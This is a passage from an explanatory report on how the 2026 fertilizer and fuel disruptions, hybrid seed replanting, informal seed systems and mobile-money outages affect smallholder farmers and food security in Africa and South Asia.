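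FEWS NET (2026), a famine early-warning service, warned in April that the risk in southern Africa would come with the next planting season. It singled out Malawi, Zambia and Zimbabwe, where farmers use fertilizer at rates above the global median. Planting began in late 2026, and the main harvest will not come until about April 2027.

The evidence so far is mostly about fertilizer purchases rather than harvests. IFDC cites a 2026 study of Ghana, Kenya and Morocco in which farmers reported buying less fertilizer, delaying purchases, planting less land or switching to crops that need fewer inputs. A survey of governments by the Agricultural Market Information System, which tracks the main food crops for the G20, found that the crisis began more as a price shock than a physical shortage. Farmers who had bought early had enough, while those who had waited for lower prices paid more. Smallholders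 can rarely buy early because they have little cash until they sell a harvest. Aaron Moore's yellowing pepper plants in Liberia fit this pattern, though one plot can't show how common it is.

World grain figures look almost normal. In September FAO forecast cereal production of 2,980 million tonnes for 2026, 2 percent less than in 2025 but still the second-largest harvest on record. Rural Voice's *FAO Cuts 2026 Global Cereal Output Forecast by 3.4 MT* reports that the latest cut was mainly to maize, after hot and dry weather in Europe. FAO's *World Food Situation* (2026) had raised the forecast to 2,999 million tonnes by 6 November. These are estimates, since the year isn't over, and they are a poor guide to the harvests of smallholders, who grow a modest part of the world's traded grain.

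Forecasts for 2027 are much worse. Zimbabwe's cabinet projected a cereal harvest of 1.6 million tonnes for 2026/27 against a need of 2.3 million. IFPRI's model of Malawi also projects much more hunger. FAO has warned of lower yields into 2027. In November, a senior UN official told the COP31 climate talks that the lack of fertilizer could push millions into poverty (Al-Monitor, *UN official urges Iran, US to let fertilisers through Hormuz Strait*, 2026).

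Most of these projections combine the effects of the fertilizer shortage and El Niño, which will be hard to separate even after the harvest. The two also interact. Maize that is short of water can't make much use of nitrogen, so a farmer without fertilizer loses less by lacking it in a severe drought than if the rains turn out to be good. The experience of 2022 is a reason to doubt the most alarming projections, but this time the disruption has lasted into a second planting season. Crop prices had also barely risen by April 2026, so fertilizer was about as hard to afford as in 2022 (AMIS 2026).

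### Does low use mean low dependence?

The calculations so far support the view that smallholders would cope. A farmer who applies 18 kilograms of fertilizer per hectare has little to lose, while the rice farmer in the table is in much more danger. If fertilizer vanished everywhere, harvest losses would be worst in places such as the Indian plains, eastern China and the Mekong delta, which are all better connected than rural Malawi.

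But the African average combines farmers who use fertilizer with farmers who don't. Sheahan and Barrett found that about a third of farming households in their six countries used chemical fertilizer. If all farmers had plots of equal size and a third of them applied all the fertilizer, those farmers would use 54 kilograms per hectare and would lose about 860 kilograms of maize per hectare without it. The other two-thirds would lose nothing directly.

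Smallholders who use fertilizer also tend to be the ones who sell crops. Jayne and colleagues have found that in several countries of eastern and southern Africa, as few as 2 or 3 percent of smallholders can account for half of the maize that smallholders sell. A family of six with two hectares might use 60 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare and harvest 3.5 tonnes per hectare, or 7 tonnes in total. It eats 1.3 tonnes and sells 5.7. Without the fertilizer, the harvest falls by 1.9 tonnes, or 27 percent. The family still eats 1.3 tonnes, so its sales fall by a third, to 3.8 tonnes.

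The lost harvest therefore leaves less grain on the market, where farmers who use no fertilizer buy much of their food. A family in Niger that has never used urea could harvest as much as usual and still go hungry, because a larger farm 100 kilometres away had no urea and grain prices rose in the hungry season.

South Asia's poor are similarly exposed and stand to lose more. The rice and wheat that poor rural Indians buy come from some of the most heavily fertilized land in the world. The Indian government has given farmers more protection from the 2026 shock by holding down fertilizer prices and directing gas to domestic factories, but it needs both money and gas to keep doing so.

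### Several seasons without fertilizer

Losses could grow after the first season as phosphate in the soil runs down, or shrink as farmers adapt. Phosphate stays in the soil for years, so a field that has had plenty can do without more for a while. Nitrogen mostly washes away, escapes to the air or leaves with the crop, so a shortage reduces harvests right away. Farmers can adapt by growing beans, groundnuts and other legumes, which capture nitrogen from the air with the help of bacteria in their roots and leave some behind for the next crop. Some Malawian farming groups see the Gulf disruption as a chance to move in that direction.

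Manure also helps, as Masozi Takondwa Moyo found on her half-acre in northern Malawi. But a family with no animals has very little of it. The nutrients in manure come from grass and crops that grew nearby, so spreading it on one field usually takes nutrients from another place.

African soils have few nutrients to spare. In 1990 the soil scientists Jetse Stoorvogel and Eric Smaling estimated that cropland south of the Sahara lost about 22 kilograms more nitrogen per hectare each year than it received, mostly through harvested crops and erosion. The exact figure is disputed because erosion is hard to measure and soil lost from one field often lands on another. In August 2025 Malawi's government launched a ten-year plan to reverse the loss of soil fertility, partly by using more synthetic fertilizer.

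Without fertilizer, yields fall and then settle at a low level. Smaller harvests take fewer nutrients out of the soil, and rain, dust, bacteria and decaying soil matter can supply that smaller amount. A wheat plot at Rothamsted in England has had no fertilizer or manure since the 1840s and still yields about a tonne per hectare, as do many unfertilized African maize fields. At that yield, a half-acre produces roughly 200 kilograms of grain, enough to feed a family of six for eight weeks.

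## Can these farms run without imported fuel and seed?

Most African smallholders could plant and harvest without imported fuel, because they work their fields by hand. Trading would be much harder, since the grain that families buy in the hungry season usually comes by lorry. Seed is less of a worry for most crops, but hybrid maize growers have to buy new seed every year to keep their yields up, and many vegetable growers also buy theirs.

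### Where the diesel goes

FAO estimated in the early 2000s that people with hand tools prepared about 65 percent of the cropland in sub-Saharan Africa, animals 25 percent and tractors 10 percent. In South Asia tractors prepared about 40 percent, and they have spread since.

A family that owns no tractor can still depend on other people's engines. It may hire a tractor for a morning, carry maize to a neighbour's diesel mill and ride a motorcycle taxi to the clinic. The table gives rough figures for typical machines, animals and people.

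| Job | With fuel | Without fuel |
|---|---|---|
| Ploughing a hectare | 2 to 4 hours by tractor | About 60 hours with oxen, or 500 with a hoe |
| Grinding a day's maize for six people | A few minutes at a diesel mill | One to two hours with a pestle and mortar |
| Threshing rice | Hundreds of kilos an hour for a small crew | 20 to 40 kilos an hour for each person beating sheaves; more with a pedal thresher |
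| Watering 0.1 hectares of vegetables | Petrol pump | About two hours a day on a treadle pump, or a small solar pump |
| Watering a hectare of dry-season rice | Diesel pump using 100 litres or more | A large solar pump; too much work for people |
| Drinking water | Motor pump | Hand pump, which many villages already use |
| Moving a tonne 1,000 km inland | About 22 litres by lorry | Two ox carts, some 50 days each way |
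| A 20 km trip to a clinic | Half an hour by motorcycle | Two hours by bicycle or five on foot |

Milling uses very little fuel. A small diesel mill grinds roughly 50 kilograms of maize per litre, so a family of six that eats 1.3 tonnes a year needs about 26 litres. Without the mill, someone, nearly always a woman or a girl, has to pound the grain by hand. Many older villagers grew up doing this, so few people would starve for lack of a mill. But pounding takes two hours a day, which is a lot of time to lose in the weeding season.

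**Irrigation** is harder to replace, because the work depends on how much water people must lift. A person on a treadle pump (a foot pump that works like a stair-climbing machine) delivers about 40 watts of useful power. A tenth of a hectare of vegetables might need 500 cubic metres of water in a season. Raising that by six metres takes about 8 kilowatt-hours, or two hours of treading a day for 100 days. A hectare of dry-season rice needs about 10,000 cubic metres, or about 4,000 hours of treading at the same lift.

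A solar pump can replace a diesel one, but one big enough for a rice field costs several thousand dollars. Bangladesh grows more than half its rice in the dry season, using more than a million diesel pumps, and had only a few thousand solar ones by the mid-2020s. Sub-Saharan Africa would lose much less if its pumps ran out of fuel, since farmers there irrigate only about 4 percent of their cropland.

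Lorries use little diesel for what they carry. A lorry with 30 tonnes of fertilizer burns perhaps 660 litres on a 1,000-kilometre trip inland and the empty return, or about 1.1 litres per 50-kilogram bag. Doubling the price of diesel adds only a few dollars to the cost of the bag. Without diesel, however, the fertilizer would stay at the port, because ox carts could cover the last 20 kilometres from a market town but couldn't replace the long haul.

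Oxen are also slow to bring back. Cuba returned to them when Soviet fuel stopped coming in the 1990s, but a calf needs three or four years before it can pull a plough. In Bangladesh, hired two-wheeled tractors now prepare most of the land, and few plough animals remain. In much of humid central and West Africa, tsetse flies infect cattle with a disease that often kills them, so farmers there use hoes whether or not diesel is available.

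Villages can generally pump their own water, but many herders in the dry parts of Kenya, Somalia and Ethiopia water their animals at deep boreholes with diesel pumps. A hand pump can't deliver enough for hundreds of cattle. These herders also buy much of their grain. They may own no machine more complicated than a phone, but they would be in trouble within days if the fuel ran out.

### How long would the fuel last?

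Burkhardt's *Iran war triggers hunt to secure new fuel supplies in Africa* reports that East and southern Africa get about 75 percent of their fuel imports from the Middle East. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz therefore put immediate pressure on the region's reserves. Many African countries hold less than three weeks of fuel, and some only a few days, according to Gulf Times' *Iran war leaves Kenya tracking tankers for Mideast supply*. No African country is a member of the International Energy Agency, which requires its members to hold reserves equal to 90 days of net oil imports.

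The table also uses figures from allAfrica's *Kenya Petrol Cover Drops to 16 Days Amid Middle East Crisis*, allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026), News Central's *Zambia Assures Citizens of Stable Fuel Supply* and TRT Afrika.

| Country | Where the fuel comes from | Days of stock in 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malawi | Imports all of it | 15, before the war | Gulf Times |
| Kenya | Imports all of it | 16 of petrol, 19 of diesel (April) | allAfrica |
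| Rwanda | About 95 percent of imports pass through Dar es Salaam | 45 at most | allAfrica |
| Zambia | Imports all of it | 19 of petrol, 60 of diesel | News Central |
| Tanzania | Imports all of it | 78 of petrol, 50 of diesel (March) | TRT Afrika |
| Ghana | Refines about a third | About 60 | Burkhardt |
| Nigeria | Can refine more than it uses | "Weeks" | Burkhardt |

These numbers depend on the date of the count. Kenya's fuel cargoes normally arrive about every six weeks, according to The Standard's *Revealed*, so 16 days may be close to the usual low point between ships. In April the government expected petrol deliveries to cover another 47 days. Kenya had planned a three-month reserve but never found the $1 billion to build it.

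National totals also don't show where the fuel is. In March the head of Kenya's fuel retailers' association told Burkhardt that the biggest suppliers were rationing and that a few distributors had run out in the villages. DW's *Iran war leaves few solutions to Africa's fuel shortages* (2026) reported in April that filling stations were about 20 percent short, which suppliers blamed mostly on panic buying. Yet in October the energy minister said Kenya had not had a fuel shortage, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). Both accounts could be roughly true, because villages can run out while the country still has fuel in its depots.

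A small reserve could last a long time if a government saved it for essential work. Malawi burns about two million litres of petrol and diesel a day, so a 15-day stock is about 30 million litres. Hauling a year's fertilizer, 400,000 tonnes, over 1,000 kilometres would take about 9 million litres. But the government would have to stop fuel sales to private cars almost at once, and it might not put farms first. When fuel ran short in Ethiopia, the government told suppliers to serve its own projects first.

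### What dearer and scarcer fuel did in 2026

Fuel prices rose much more in poor countries than in rich ones. Between late February and the end of August, diesel prices rose about 83 percent in Nigeria and 9 percent in Ireland, according to UN trade figures in allAfrica (2026). Petrol rose by about 51 percent in Myanmar and 3 percent in Sweden. Local taxes, subsidies and exchange rates explain part of the difference.

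Nigeria's increase came even though the country now refines enough fuel for itself. The Dangote refinery outside Lagos can process 650,000 barrels a day, against national demand of about 493,000. A private refinery sells at close to the world price, so Nigerians avoided shortages but still paid far more. In a worldwide loss of industry, the refinery would help only as long as its engineers could keep it supplied with crude oil, electricity and spare parts.

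Tanzania's price cap on diesel rose by a third on 1 April, from about $1.10 to $1.46 a litre. If fuel makes up 40 percent of a haulier's costs, the increase raises the cost of moving a load by about 13 percent. Families who never buy diesel then pay more for goods that come by road. Earlier research cited by allAfrica found that an increase of 25 cents a litre could cut household purchasing power in developing countries by more than 5 percent on average.

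Some governments held prices down for a while. Rwanda kept diesel at the old price until June, then raised it by a third, with a subsidy still covering 18 percent of the true cost. Kenya raised pump prices in October to limit government spending (Gonzalez, 2026, *Kenya hikes fuel prices to tame government costs*). Bangladesh spent 85 percent more on fuel imports in the first 11 months of its 2025–26 financial year than a year earlier (The Daily Star, 2026, *Fuel import bill jumps 85% amid Middle East conflict*), leaving less money for other imports, including fertilizer.

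By October, Malawi had the most expensive petrol in Africa after years of chronic shortages, according to AFP's *Malawi's fuel shortages, record prices deepen economic crisis* (2026). At the start of that month, city filling stations were getting about 30 percent of their normal diesel and remote stations were getting none, the head of the fuel retailers' association said in allAfrica's *Malawi's Fuel Shortage Is a Forex Crisis Wearing a Different Face* (2026). Roadside sellers charged 10,000 to 15,000 kwacha a litre for diesel when the official price was 5,863.

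Lorries in Malawi queued for fuel for up to a week. *Diesel scarcity stalls economic activity* (Mhone, 2026) describes trucks and machinery standing idle while businesses waited for diesel. In late October, a check of eight filling stations in Blantyre, the main commercial city, found diesel at one and petrol at none (Phiri, 2026, *Malawi*). A month later, black-market petrol cost 20,000 kwacha a litre and transport had become more expensive (Ndazi, 2026, *Fuel crisis bleeds Malawi economy*).

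The war was only part of the cause, because Malawi was also short of the dollars it needed for fuel imports, which cost about $40 million a month. Retailers mainly blamed the dollar shortage, while the government also blamed the Middle East conflict and regional supply problems. By late November motorists in the north could buy fuel without queuing, and the information minister promised normal supplies elsewhere within days, according to allAfrica's *East Africa* (2026). The energy ministry had already missed a deadline in October.

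The timing was bad for farmers because lorries normally deliver seed and fertilizer in the weeks before the rains, which begin around November. Fertilizer that arrives three weeks late may be of little use to maize already in the ground.

Evidence on planting consists mostly of warnings. In Taraba State, in eastern Nigeria, farmers who irrigate with petrol and diesel pumps said that fuel prices could force many of them to skip the next season, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026). They were already paying more for fertilizer, labour and hired tractors, while some crops sold for very little. Farmers lobbying for help have a reason to overstate their difficulties, but the warning is plausible because pumping is one of the biggest costs of dry-season farming.

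Farmers seem to have switched to crops that are cheaper to grow where they could. Enock Chikava, a Gates Foundation director whose family farms in southern Zimbabwe, writes in allAfrica (2026) that the community there was planting more sorghum and groundnuts, which need fewer bought inputs. His mother had already switched from maize to millet after a drought. The switch was possible because seed for these crops is easy to get without a seed company. However, Chikava's job is to promote this kind of change, and his family is only one example.

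### Why farmers buy hybrid maize seed every year

Hybrid seed comes from a controlled cross, and it loses much of its advantage when farmers replant the harvest. To make it, breeders first self-pollinate maize plants for several generations. These inbred lines are weak because each plant carries two identical copies of almost every gene, including the harmful ones. When breeders cross two unrelated lines, every plant gets one copy from each parent, so a good copy usually masks the effect of a bad one. The crop is vigorous and uniform.

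A farmer who replants that harvest reshuffles the genes, and some plants get two identical copies again. The expected loss is:

loss = *f* × (yield of the hybrid − average yield of its inbred parents)

Here *f* is the chance that a plant's two copies of a gene come from the same inbred line. It is one half if the hybrid has two inbred parents, three eighths for a three-way cross (a hybrid crossed with a third line) and one quarter for a cross of two hybrids made from four lines. If the inbred lines yield 30 percent as much as the hybrid, replanting lowers the yield by 35, 26 or 18 percent respectively. Seed companies in eastern and southern Africa sell many three-way crosses because the seed is cheaper to produce.

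Field results are similar. In trials reported in the early 2000s by the maize breeders Kevin Pixley and Marianne Bänziger, replanted hybrids yielded about 32 percent less than fresh seed, while replanted open-pollinated varieties (non-hybrid maize whose offspring largely resemble their parents) yielded about 5 percent less.

Most of the yield loss happens in the first replanted crop. If the plants keep pollinating each other at random and the farmer saves seed from plenty of cobs, *f* stays about the same in later generations and the yield levels off, apart from the effect of pollen from neighbouring fields. Farmers can keep replanting hybrid maize, although it is a mediocre crop.

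Hybrid use varies widely between countries. The economist Augustine Langyintuo and colleagues estimated that around 2007, improved maize, mostly hybrids, covered 70 to 80 percent of the maize land in Kenya, Zambia and Zimbabwe. It covered about 22 percent in Malawi and less than 20 percent in Ethiopia, Tanzania and Mozambique. Subsidies have since spread hybrids further, especially in Malawi. In Asia, Indian farmers plant hybrids on most of their pearl millet land and Chinese farmers on about half of their rice land, so, as in Africa, the better-connected countries depend more on bought seed.

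Companies in Kenya, Zambia, Zimbabwe and South Africa grow much of the region's hybrid maize seed, and it reaches farmers by road, so calling it "imported" can be misleading. If the ports closed, those companies could keep supplying seed as long as they had their parent lines, some power for drying and diesel for delivery.

A closed port would hurt vegetable growers more, because much of their seed comes from overseas companies. Aaron Moore, the Liberian vegetable farmer, could save seed from ripe peppers fairly easily, though seed saved from hybrid plants would give him a mixed crop. But cabbages, carrots and most onions need a cold spell before they flower, so farmers in hot lowlands can't produce their seed. They could do without cabbages more easily than without maize.

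### The seed that farmers get for themselves

Most smallholders rely on the informal seed system, in which farmers save seed, swap it or buy it in local markets rather than from certified companies. *Seed systems smallholder farmers use* (McGuire and Sperling, 2015) reports a survey of 2,592 households in Malawi, Kenya, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Haiti, South Sudan and Zimbabwe between 2009 and 2012. Farmers named every source of seed for their three main crops in the season surveyed. By weight, about 90 percent of that seed came from informal sources and 2.4 percent from shops selling certified seed.

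The 90 percent figure mostly reflects Haiti and South Sudan, which had very weak commercial seed sectors and account for 77 percent of the seed in the survey. Informal sources supplied only 68 percent in Malawi and 82 percent in Kenya. Weighting all six countries equally would lower the figure to about 84 percent. The researchers also worked in places where governments or aid agencies were active, so farmers there probably got more free seed than usual.

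| Crop | Own harvest | Friends and neighbours | Local market | Seed shops | Government and aid agencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maize | 30 | 10 | 42 | 6 | 11 |
| Sorghum | 51 | 12 | 28 | under 1 | 8 |
| Millets | 45 | 21 | 19 | 1 | 15 |
| Common beans | 10 | 1 | 81 | 1 | 6 |
| Groundnuts | 35 | 6 | 52 | under 1 | 7 |
| Cassava | 53 | 32 | 10 | 0 | 5 |

*Percent of seed by weight; McGuire and Sperling convert cassava cuttings to an equivalent weight.*

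Farmers who grow sorghum, millet and cassava come closest to being self-reliant. Cassava grows from pieces of stem, and a family that runs out can usually cut some from a neighbour's field. But the cuttings survive for only a few weeks after harvest, so farmers can't store a reserve. A frost or long drought that killed the plants over a wide area would destroy the planting material along with the crop.

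Any farmer can multiply beans, but saving enough seed is hard. A hectare takes about 80 kilograms of seed and may yield only 600, so a family has to save more than an eighth of its harvest and protect it from weevils for months. Many give up and buy beans in the market when the rains come. Maize needs only about 25 kilograms of seed a hectare. Masozi Takondwa Moyo's half-acre in northern Malawi would take five kilograms, or 2 percent of her harvest in the drought year of 2024.

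Farmers paid cash for about 55 percent of their seed. In two districts of eastern Kenya, they spent about $10 per season on seed from local markets and neighbours, roughly half the price of a small goat. In the district with good roads, they spent nearly another $10 in shops.

Informal seed can still cost money and come from outside the area. Traders bring the beans sold in village markets from other districts, usually by road, so a long fuel shortage would also cause a shortage of bean seed.

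### Seed supplies in war, drought and hyperinflation

Informal seed supplies have held up well in several disasters. Zimbabwe normally has one of the strongest commercial seed industries in Africa. In mid-2009, just after hyperinflation destroyed the currency, legal trade in seed and fertilizer had nearly stopped, and shops supplied 6 percent of the seed in McGuire and Sperling's sample. Local markets supplied only 10 percent, because people had no usable money. Farmers took 45 percent from their own grain and got 22 percent from friends and relatives. Most of the rest came from the government and aid agencies.

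In 2010, after a long civil war, South Sudan had only about 50 kilometres of paved road. Farmers there still got 42 percent of their seed from their own harvests and a third from local markets. In northern Katanga, a part of Congo with continuing conflict, informal sources supplied about 97 percent of seed. Haiti in 2010 is weaker evidence that local seed supply survives disruption, since more than 90 percent of the survey sites were outside the area the earthquake hit directly.

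Louise Sperling's study of bean farming in Rwanda after the 1994 genocide and war is a more direct test. She found that farmers had kept most of their varieties and could still get seed, largely from their own stores and local markets. Potatoes did worse because farmers relied more on official programmes for healthy planting stock.

Drought affects seed differently because it ruins the harvest from which farmers would have saved seed. After repeated droughts, farmers in southern Malawi got 28 percent of their seed from their own stocks in 2011, and those in eastern and coastal Kenya got 36 percent. They turned to markets to make up much of the shortfall. McGuire and Sperling conclude that the common belief that stressed farmers save their seed before anything else is too simple.

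None of these cases involved a failure everywhere at once. Zimbabwe had aid agencies, and drought-hit Kenyans could buy beans from wetter districts. If smoke from a nuclear war ruined a harvest across a whole continent, traders would have nothing to bring, and families would have to hold back seed while going hungry. Saving five kilograms of maize would be just about bearable, but saving bean seed would be much harder. The surveys also record where farmers got their seed, but not whether they got enough to plant all their land.

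### Which shortage comes first?

Fuel would run out before seed. Remote filling stations could be empty within days, and most national stocks would run out in two to eight weeks unless governments rationed them strictly. A cut-off just after planting would not affect farmers' seed supply until the next season, and seed companies usually have that season's hybrids in store already. Most farmers would start replanting grain from their hybrid crops after one or two seasons.

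Farming villages also depend more on imported fuel than on imported seed. A farmer who replants seed saved from hybrid maize still harvests about three quarters of a normal crop, before counting any loss of fertilizer. Without fuel, a village that relies on lorries for grain in the hungry season might lose most of that grain, and carts could replace only the part that comes from nearby.

The losses add up for farmers who sell maize. The family of six with two fertilized hectares, which normally sells 5.7 tonnes, would harvest 5.1 tonnes without fertilizer. Replanting seed saved from a three-way hybrid would cut that by another 26 percent, to about 3.8 tonnes. The family would still be well fed, but it would have 2.5 tonnes left to sell, less than half as much as before, and without diesel it would have to find buyers within reach of a cart.

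South Asia has the most to lose from a fuel cut-off because its farms rely on pumps and hired tractors. Farmers in the maize belt from Kenya to Zimbabwe rely on hybrid seed and on supplies hauled long distances from the coast, and landlocked Malawi started 2026 with about two weeks of fuel. West African farmers plant fewer hybrids, and Nigeria has a refinery. The people least exposed to losing imported fuel and seed are probably hoe farmers growing cassava and sorghum in central Africa and South Sudan, where bad roads already keep most traders away.

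Even there, not all farmers have their own seed. In Katanga, farmers with more than two hectares got 77 percent of their seed from their own harvests, while those with less than half a hectare got 18 percent that way and bought more than half in the market.

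## What stops when mobile payments stop?

Farmers need money for seed, diesel and grain for the hungry season, and in much of Africa they increasingly hold and send it by phone. Mobile money is an account with a phone company or its partner that people use by phone, often without internet. According to *Mobile Money accounted for $2 trillion in transactions in 2025* (2026), from the phone operators' trade association GSMA, customers need a basic phone but no bank account. They deposit and withdraw cash through an agent, usually a shopkeeper. The best-known service is M-Pesa, which the operator Safaricom launched in Kenya in 2007.

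### How a payment reaches a village

Suppose a woman in Nairobi sends her mother 1,000 shillings, about $8. She has already handed cash to an agent, who credited the same amount to her account. She dials a short code or opens a menu on her SIM card, then enters her mother's number, the amount and a PIN. Her phone needs no data connection, because the request travels over the channels phones use for calls and texts. The nearest tower passes the request to the operator's central servers, which move 1,000 shillings from her balance to her mother's and text both women.

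No banknotes have moved yet. The operator keeps money in commercial banks equal to all its customers' balances, usually in a trust that the operator's creditors can't touch. The mother then transfers her balance to a village agent, who gives her cash from his till. Money mostly flows from towns to the countryside, so a village agent tends to pay out more cash than he takes in. Every few days he has to go to town to exchange his balance for cash.

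| Step | What must work | What stops if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Sending the request | A charged phone and a tower with power | All payments near that tower |
| Carrying it to the operator | Cable or radio links | Payments across a district or region |
| Updating the balances | Central servers, their power supply and staff | Every payment in the country |
| Backing the balances | A solvent bank that can pay out notes | Agents' restocking, then public trust |
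| Paying out cash | An agent with notes in the till | Withdrawals, though people can still pay each other by phone |

When one phone tower fails, people can often walk or cycle to the next, but a failure at the payment system's central servers affects every user at once, including villagers with only a keypad phone. If an attacker corrupted the ledger instead of switching it off, the bank would still have the money, but nobody could tell how much belonged to each customer.

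### How many villagers use it?

*The State of the Industry Report on Mobile Money 2026* (Storchi, 2026, for GSMA) estimates that customers moved about $2.1 trillion through mobile money in 2025. They had 2.3 billion registered accounts, of which 593 million were active in a given month. Africa accounted for 66 percent of the value, and East Africa alone for $806 billion.

These totals are a poor measure of mobile money use in villages. If a worker deposits $100, sends it home and his family withdraws it, GSMA counts $300. The African total is about $4,000 a year for each active account, more than twice the average income per person south of the Sahara. Some of that comes from repeated counting, and much of the rest must come from shops, companies and better-off townspeople.

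Surveys of individuals are more useful. GSMA interviewed national samples of adults in 2025 and asked when they had last used mobile money.

| Country | Men who used it in the past 30 days (percent) | Women who used it in the past 30 days (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya | 95 | 92 |
| Ghana | 84 | 82 |
| Uganda | 82 | 73 |
| Nigeria | 57 | 42 |
| Bangladesh | 40 | 14 |
| Ethiopia | 21 | 9 |
| India | 20 | 6 |

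India's figures exclude payments through bank apps, which are very common there, so they understate how much Indians rely on digital payments.

Rural use can be roughly estimated for the countries where mobile money is most common. About 70 percent of Kenyans live in the countryside, and 96 or 97 percent of adults have a mobile money account. Even if every adult without an account were rural, about 94 percent of rural adults would have one. The same calculation for Uganda gives at least 85 percent. In Somalia, another heavy user, a World Bank survey published in 2018 found that about 55 percent of rural people used mobile money, many of them in places with no bank.

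Mobile money has hardly reached the Ethiopian countryside. Among Ethiopians who knew of mobile money but had no account, 38 percent of men and 30 percent of women gave the lack of an agent as a reason. Rural Ethiopians also buy relatively little of their food, so the households that could best live without markets would lose the least if mobile money failed.

Farmers with mobile money accounts don't necessarily use them for farming. The economists Martin Parlasca, Constantin Johnen and Matin Qaim found that more than 80 percent of Kenyan farmers used mobile money, but few borrowed through it to invest in their farms.

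### What arrives by phone

**Money from relatives** matters most. Transfers between individuals made up about 42 percent of the value that Storchi reports, and mobile money carried $45 billion in international remittances, three-quarters of it in sub-Saharan Africa. If maize costs 25 cents a kilogram, a $10 transfer buys 40 kilograms, enough to feed a family of six for 11 days.

**Crop sales** depend on phones much less. The World Bank's 2017 Findex survey counted about 235 million adults worldwide who had no account and received cash for farm produce. But some of their buyers, fearing robbery, carry their money as a phone balance and withdraw cash near the village. An outage could therefore delay a sale even when the farmer has never used mobile money.

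Some farm subsidies also depend on digital systems. From 2012, Nigeria sent subsidy vouchers for seed and fertilizer to farmers' phones, to be redeemed at a local dealer. Kenya now sells subsidized fertilizer in a similar way, and farmers pay their share through M-Pesa. In Malawi's programme, sellers check each buyer's national ID against a central database. Network failures in its first season, 2020–21, left many farmers queueing for fertilizer that was already in the depot.

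Mobile money also delivers aid. Nearly half of the mobile money companies in GSMA's survey worked with humanitarian organizations in 2025, paying about 80,000 people each on average. In Nepal, 870 households received $32,000 through mobile wallets, about $37 each, when extreme rain threatened floods in July 2024. The money was for moving to safety and buying food before the water came, and it would have been hard to deliver in time as cash.

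**Pay-as-you-go solar kits** depend on mobile payments even though they generate their own power. A typical kit has a small roof panel, a battery, a few lamps and a phone charger. The family pays a deposit, then perhaps 50 cents a day for a year. When a payment arrives, the company's server unlocks the kit for the days covered, either through a SIM card inside it or by texting the owner a code to type in. When the credit runs out, the kit locks itself.

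If payments stopped across a country, a family that pays weekly for its home power kit would lose its light and phone charger within seven days. Families who had finished paying would keep their power, since the company permanently unlocks paid-off kits.

### How much does mobile money help in a bad year?

The best-known evidence comes from Kenya, where the economists William Jack and Tavneet Suri interviewed the same households more than once as the mobile payment service M-Pesa spread. After a shock such as illness or a failed harvest, consumption fell by about 7 percent in households without M-Pesa but did not measurably fall in households that used it, because they received more money from a wider circle of people. Users were richer and better connected to begin with, so Jack and Suri also estimated the effect using the spread of M-Pesa agents, and got similar results.

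Emma Riley also found that after poor rains in Tanzania, mobile money users kept up their consumption while non-users in the same villages did not. For an experiment in northern Uganda, an operator placed new mobile money agents in randomly chosen areas. In places far from a bank, the share of households with very low food security fell from about 63 to 47 percent.

Suri and Jack later made the bolder claim that M-Pesa had lifted 2 percent of Kenyan households out of poverty. Milford Bateman and other critics replied that they had ignored the debts and failed businesses that came with M-Pesa. That dispute is about long-run growth and has little effect on the evidence about bad years.

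But mobile money protects a family only when someone elsewhere is doing better and can send money. A worldwide catastrophe would put many senders out of work, so the benefit would shrink even if the payment system kept working. If the system failed, families could also end up worse off than before they joined it. Kenyans used to send cash home with bus drivers and friends, and those arrangements may take a while to rebuild.

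### What has happened in real outages

Short outages are fairly common. On 5 July 2026, a power failure at one data centre stopped calls, internet and mobile money for many customers of MTN, one of Uganda's main operators, according to allAfrica's *Uganda* (2026). Services failed around midday, and engineers were still restoring them when the report came out. Traders and transport operators waited for their money, and a shopper in Kyebando was stranded without any. An internet shutdown during Uganda's 2021 election disrupted mobile money for several days.

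M-Pesa has failed too. On 28 October 2026 Kenyans had trouble making payments from about two in the morning, and Safaricom did not immediately explain why, allAfrica reported. Another failure lasted about two hours but affected more than 800,000 agents and merchants, as well as government services, according to People Daily's *M-Pesa hitch exposes risks of reliance on one provider*. For more than three days, savers on M-Shwari, a product that a Kenyan bank runs with Safaricom, could not withdraw their money, and their balances showed zero (TechCabal's *NCBA works to restore M-Shwari after outage locked customers out of savings*).

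Most people got through these failures by waiting. Sudan has had much longer ones.

Sudan's main payment platform is Bankak, a Bank of Khartoum app with more than 10 million users. It needs an internet connection and a bank account, so it isn't mobile money in GSMA's sense, but like mobile money it depends on central servers. It failed repeatedly in late August and September 2026. A Port Sudan resident quoted in Radio Dabanga's *Sudan public remain frustrated by Bankak app glitches despite update* (2026) said the problem could last more than a week or ten days. Traders refused payments because the confirmation message never arrived. Customers learned to pay in the early morning or late evening, when fewer people were using the network, and some traders would sell only for cash, according to Radio Dabanga's *Bankak outages disrupt Sudan’s digital payments and markets* (2026).

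The worst case is the blackout of February 2024, during Sudan's civil war. Industry sources told Reuters that the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), the paramilitary group fighting the army, shut down the phone networks between 5 and 7 February (Polity's *Sudanese left in the dark by RSF imposed telecoms blackout* (2024)). The head of Zain, a mobile operator, said that fighters had simply disconnected the generators powering its main database in southern Khartoum, which served the whole country (Radio Dabanga's *Communications blackout continues in large parts of Sudan*). Another operator, Sudani, restored service in the north and east after about two weeks, once it had set up a new data centre in Port Sudan, but Khartoum was still cut off after a month.

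Neighbourhood volunteers in Khartoum had been running communal kitchens with money that Sudanese abroad sent by app. Amnesty International's *Sudan* (2024) reports that transfers froze and that some recipients couldn't access money that had already arrived. Many kitchens closed. Volunteers in one district said the closures and the lack of communication affected over 50,000 families, and others in Bahri, north of the Blue Nile, reported deaths linked to the closures (Sudan Tribune's *Internet outage halts food aid, leading to deaths in Khartoum* (2024)). One woman with a large family, who had lived on transfers from relatives abroad, turned to a communal kitchen that was still open, according to The Africanists' *Communication blackout*.

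The war had already ruined shops and jobs, so the blackout was not the only cause of hunger. Most of those hurt were townspeople who bought all their food, but rural families who relied on cash aid were also at risk. Islamic Relief warned that it might have to stop payments in Darfur and other regions (allAfrica).

### Would people go back to cash?

Villagers used cash until quite recently and could plausibly do so again. Over half of the money that entered mobile accounts in December 2025 came in as banknotes, so cash is still common. People also switch back when they have a reason to. Storchi reports that customers sent and withdrew markedly less after Tanzania began taxing mobile transfers. GSMA's members dislike these taxes, but Ghanaians also told independent pollsters that they were using mobile money less after a similar levy in 2022.

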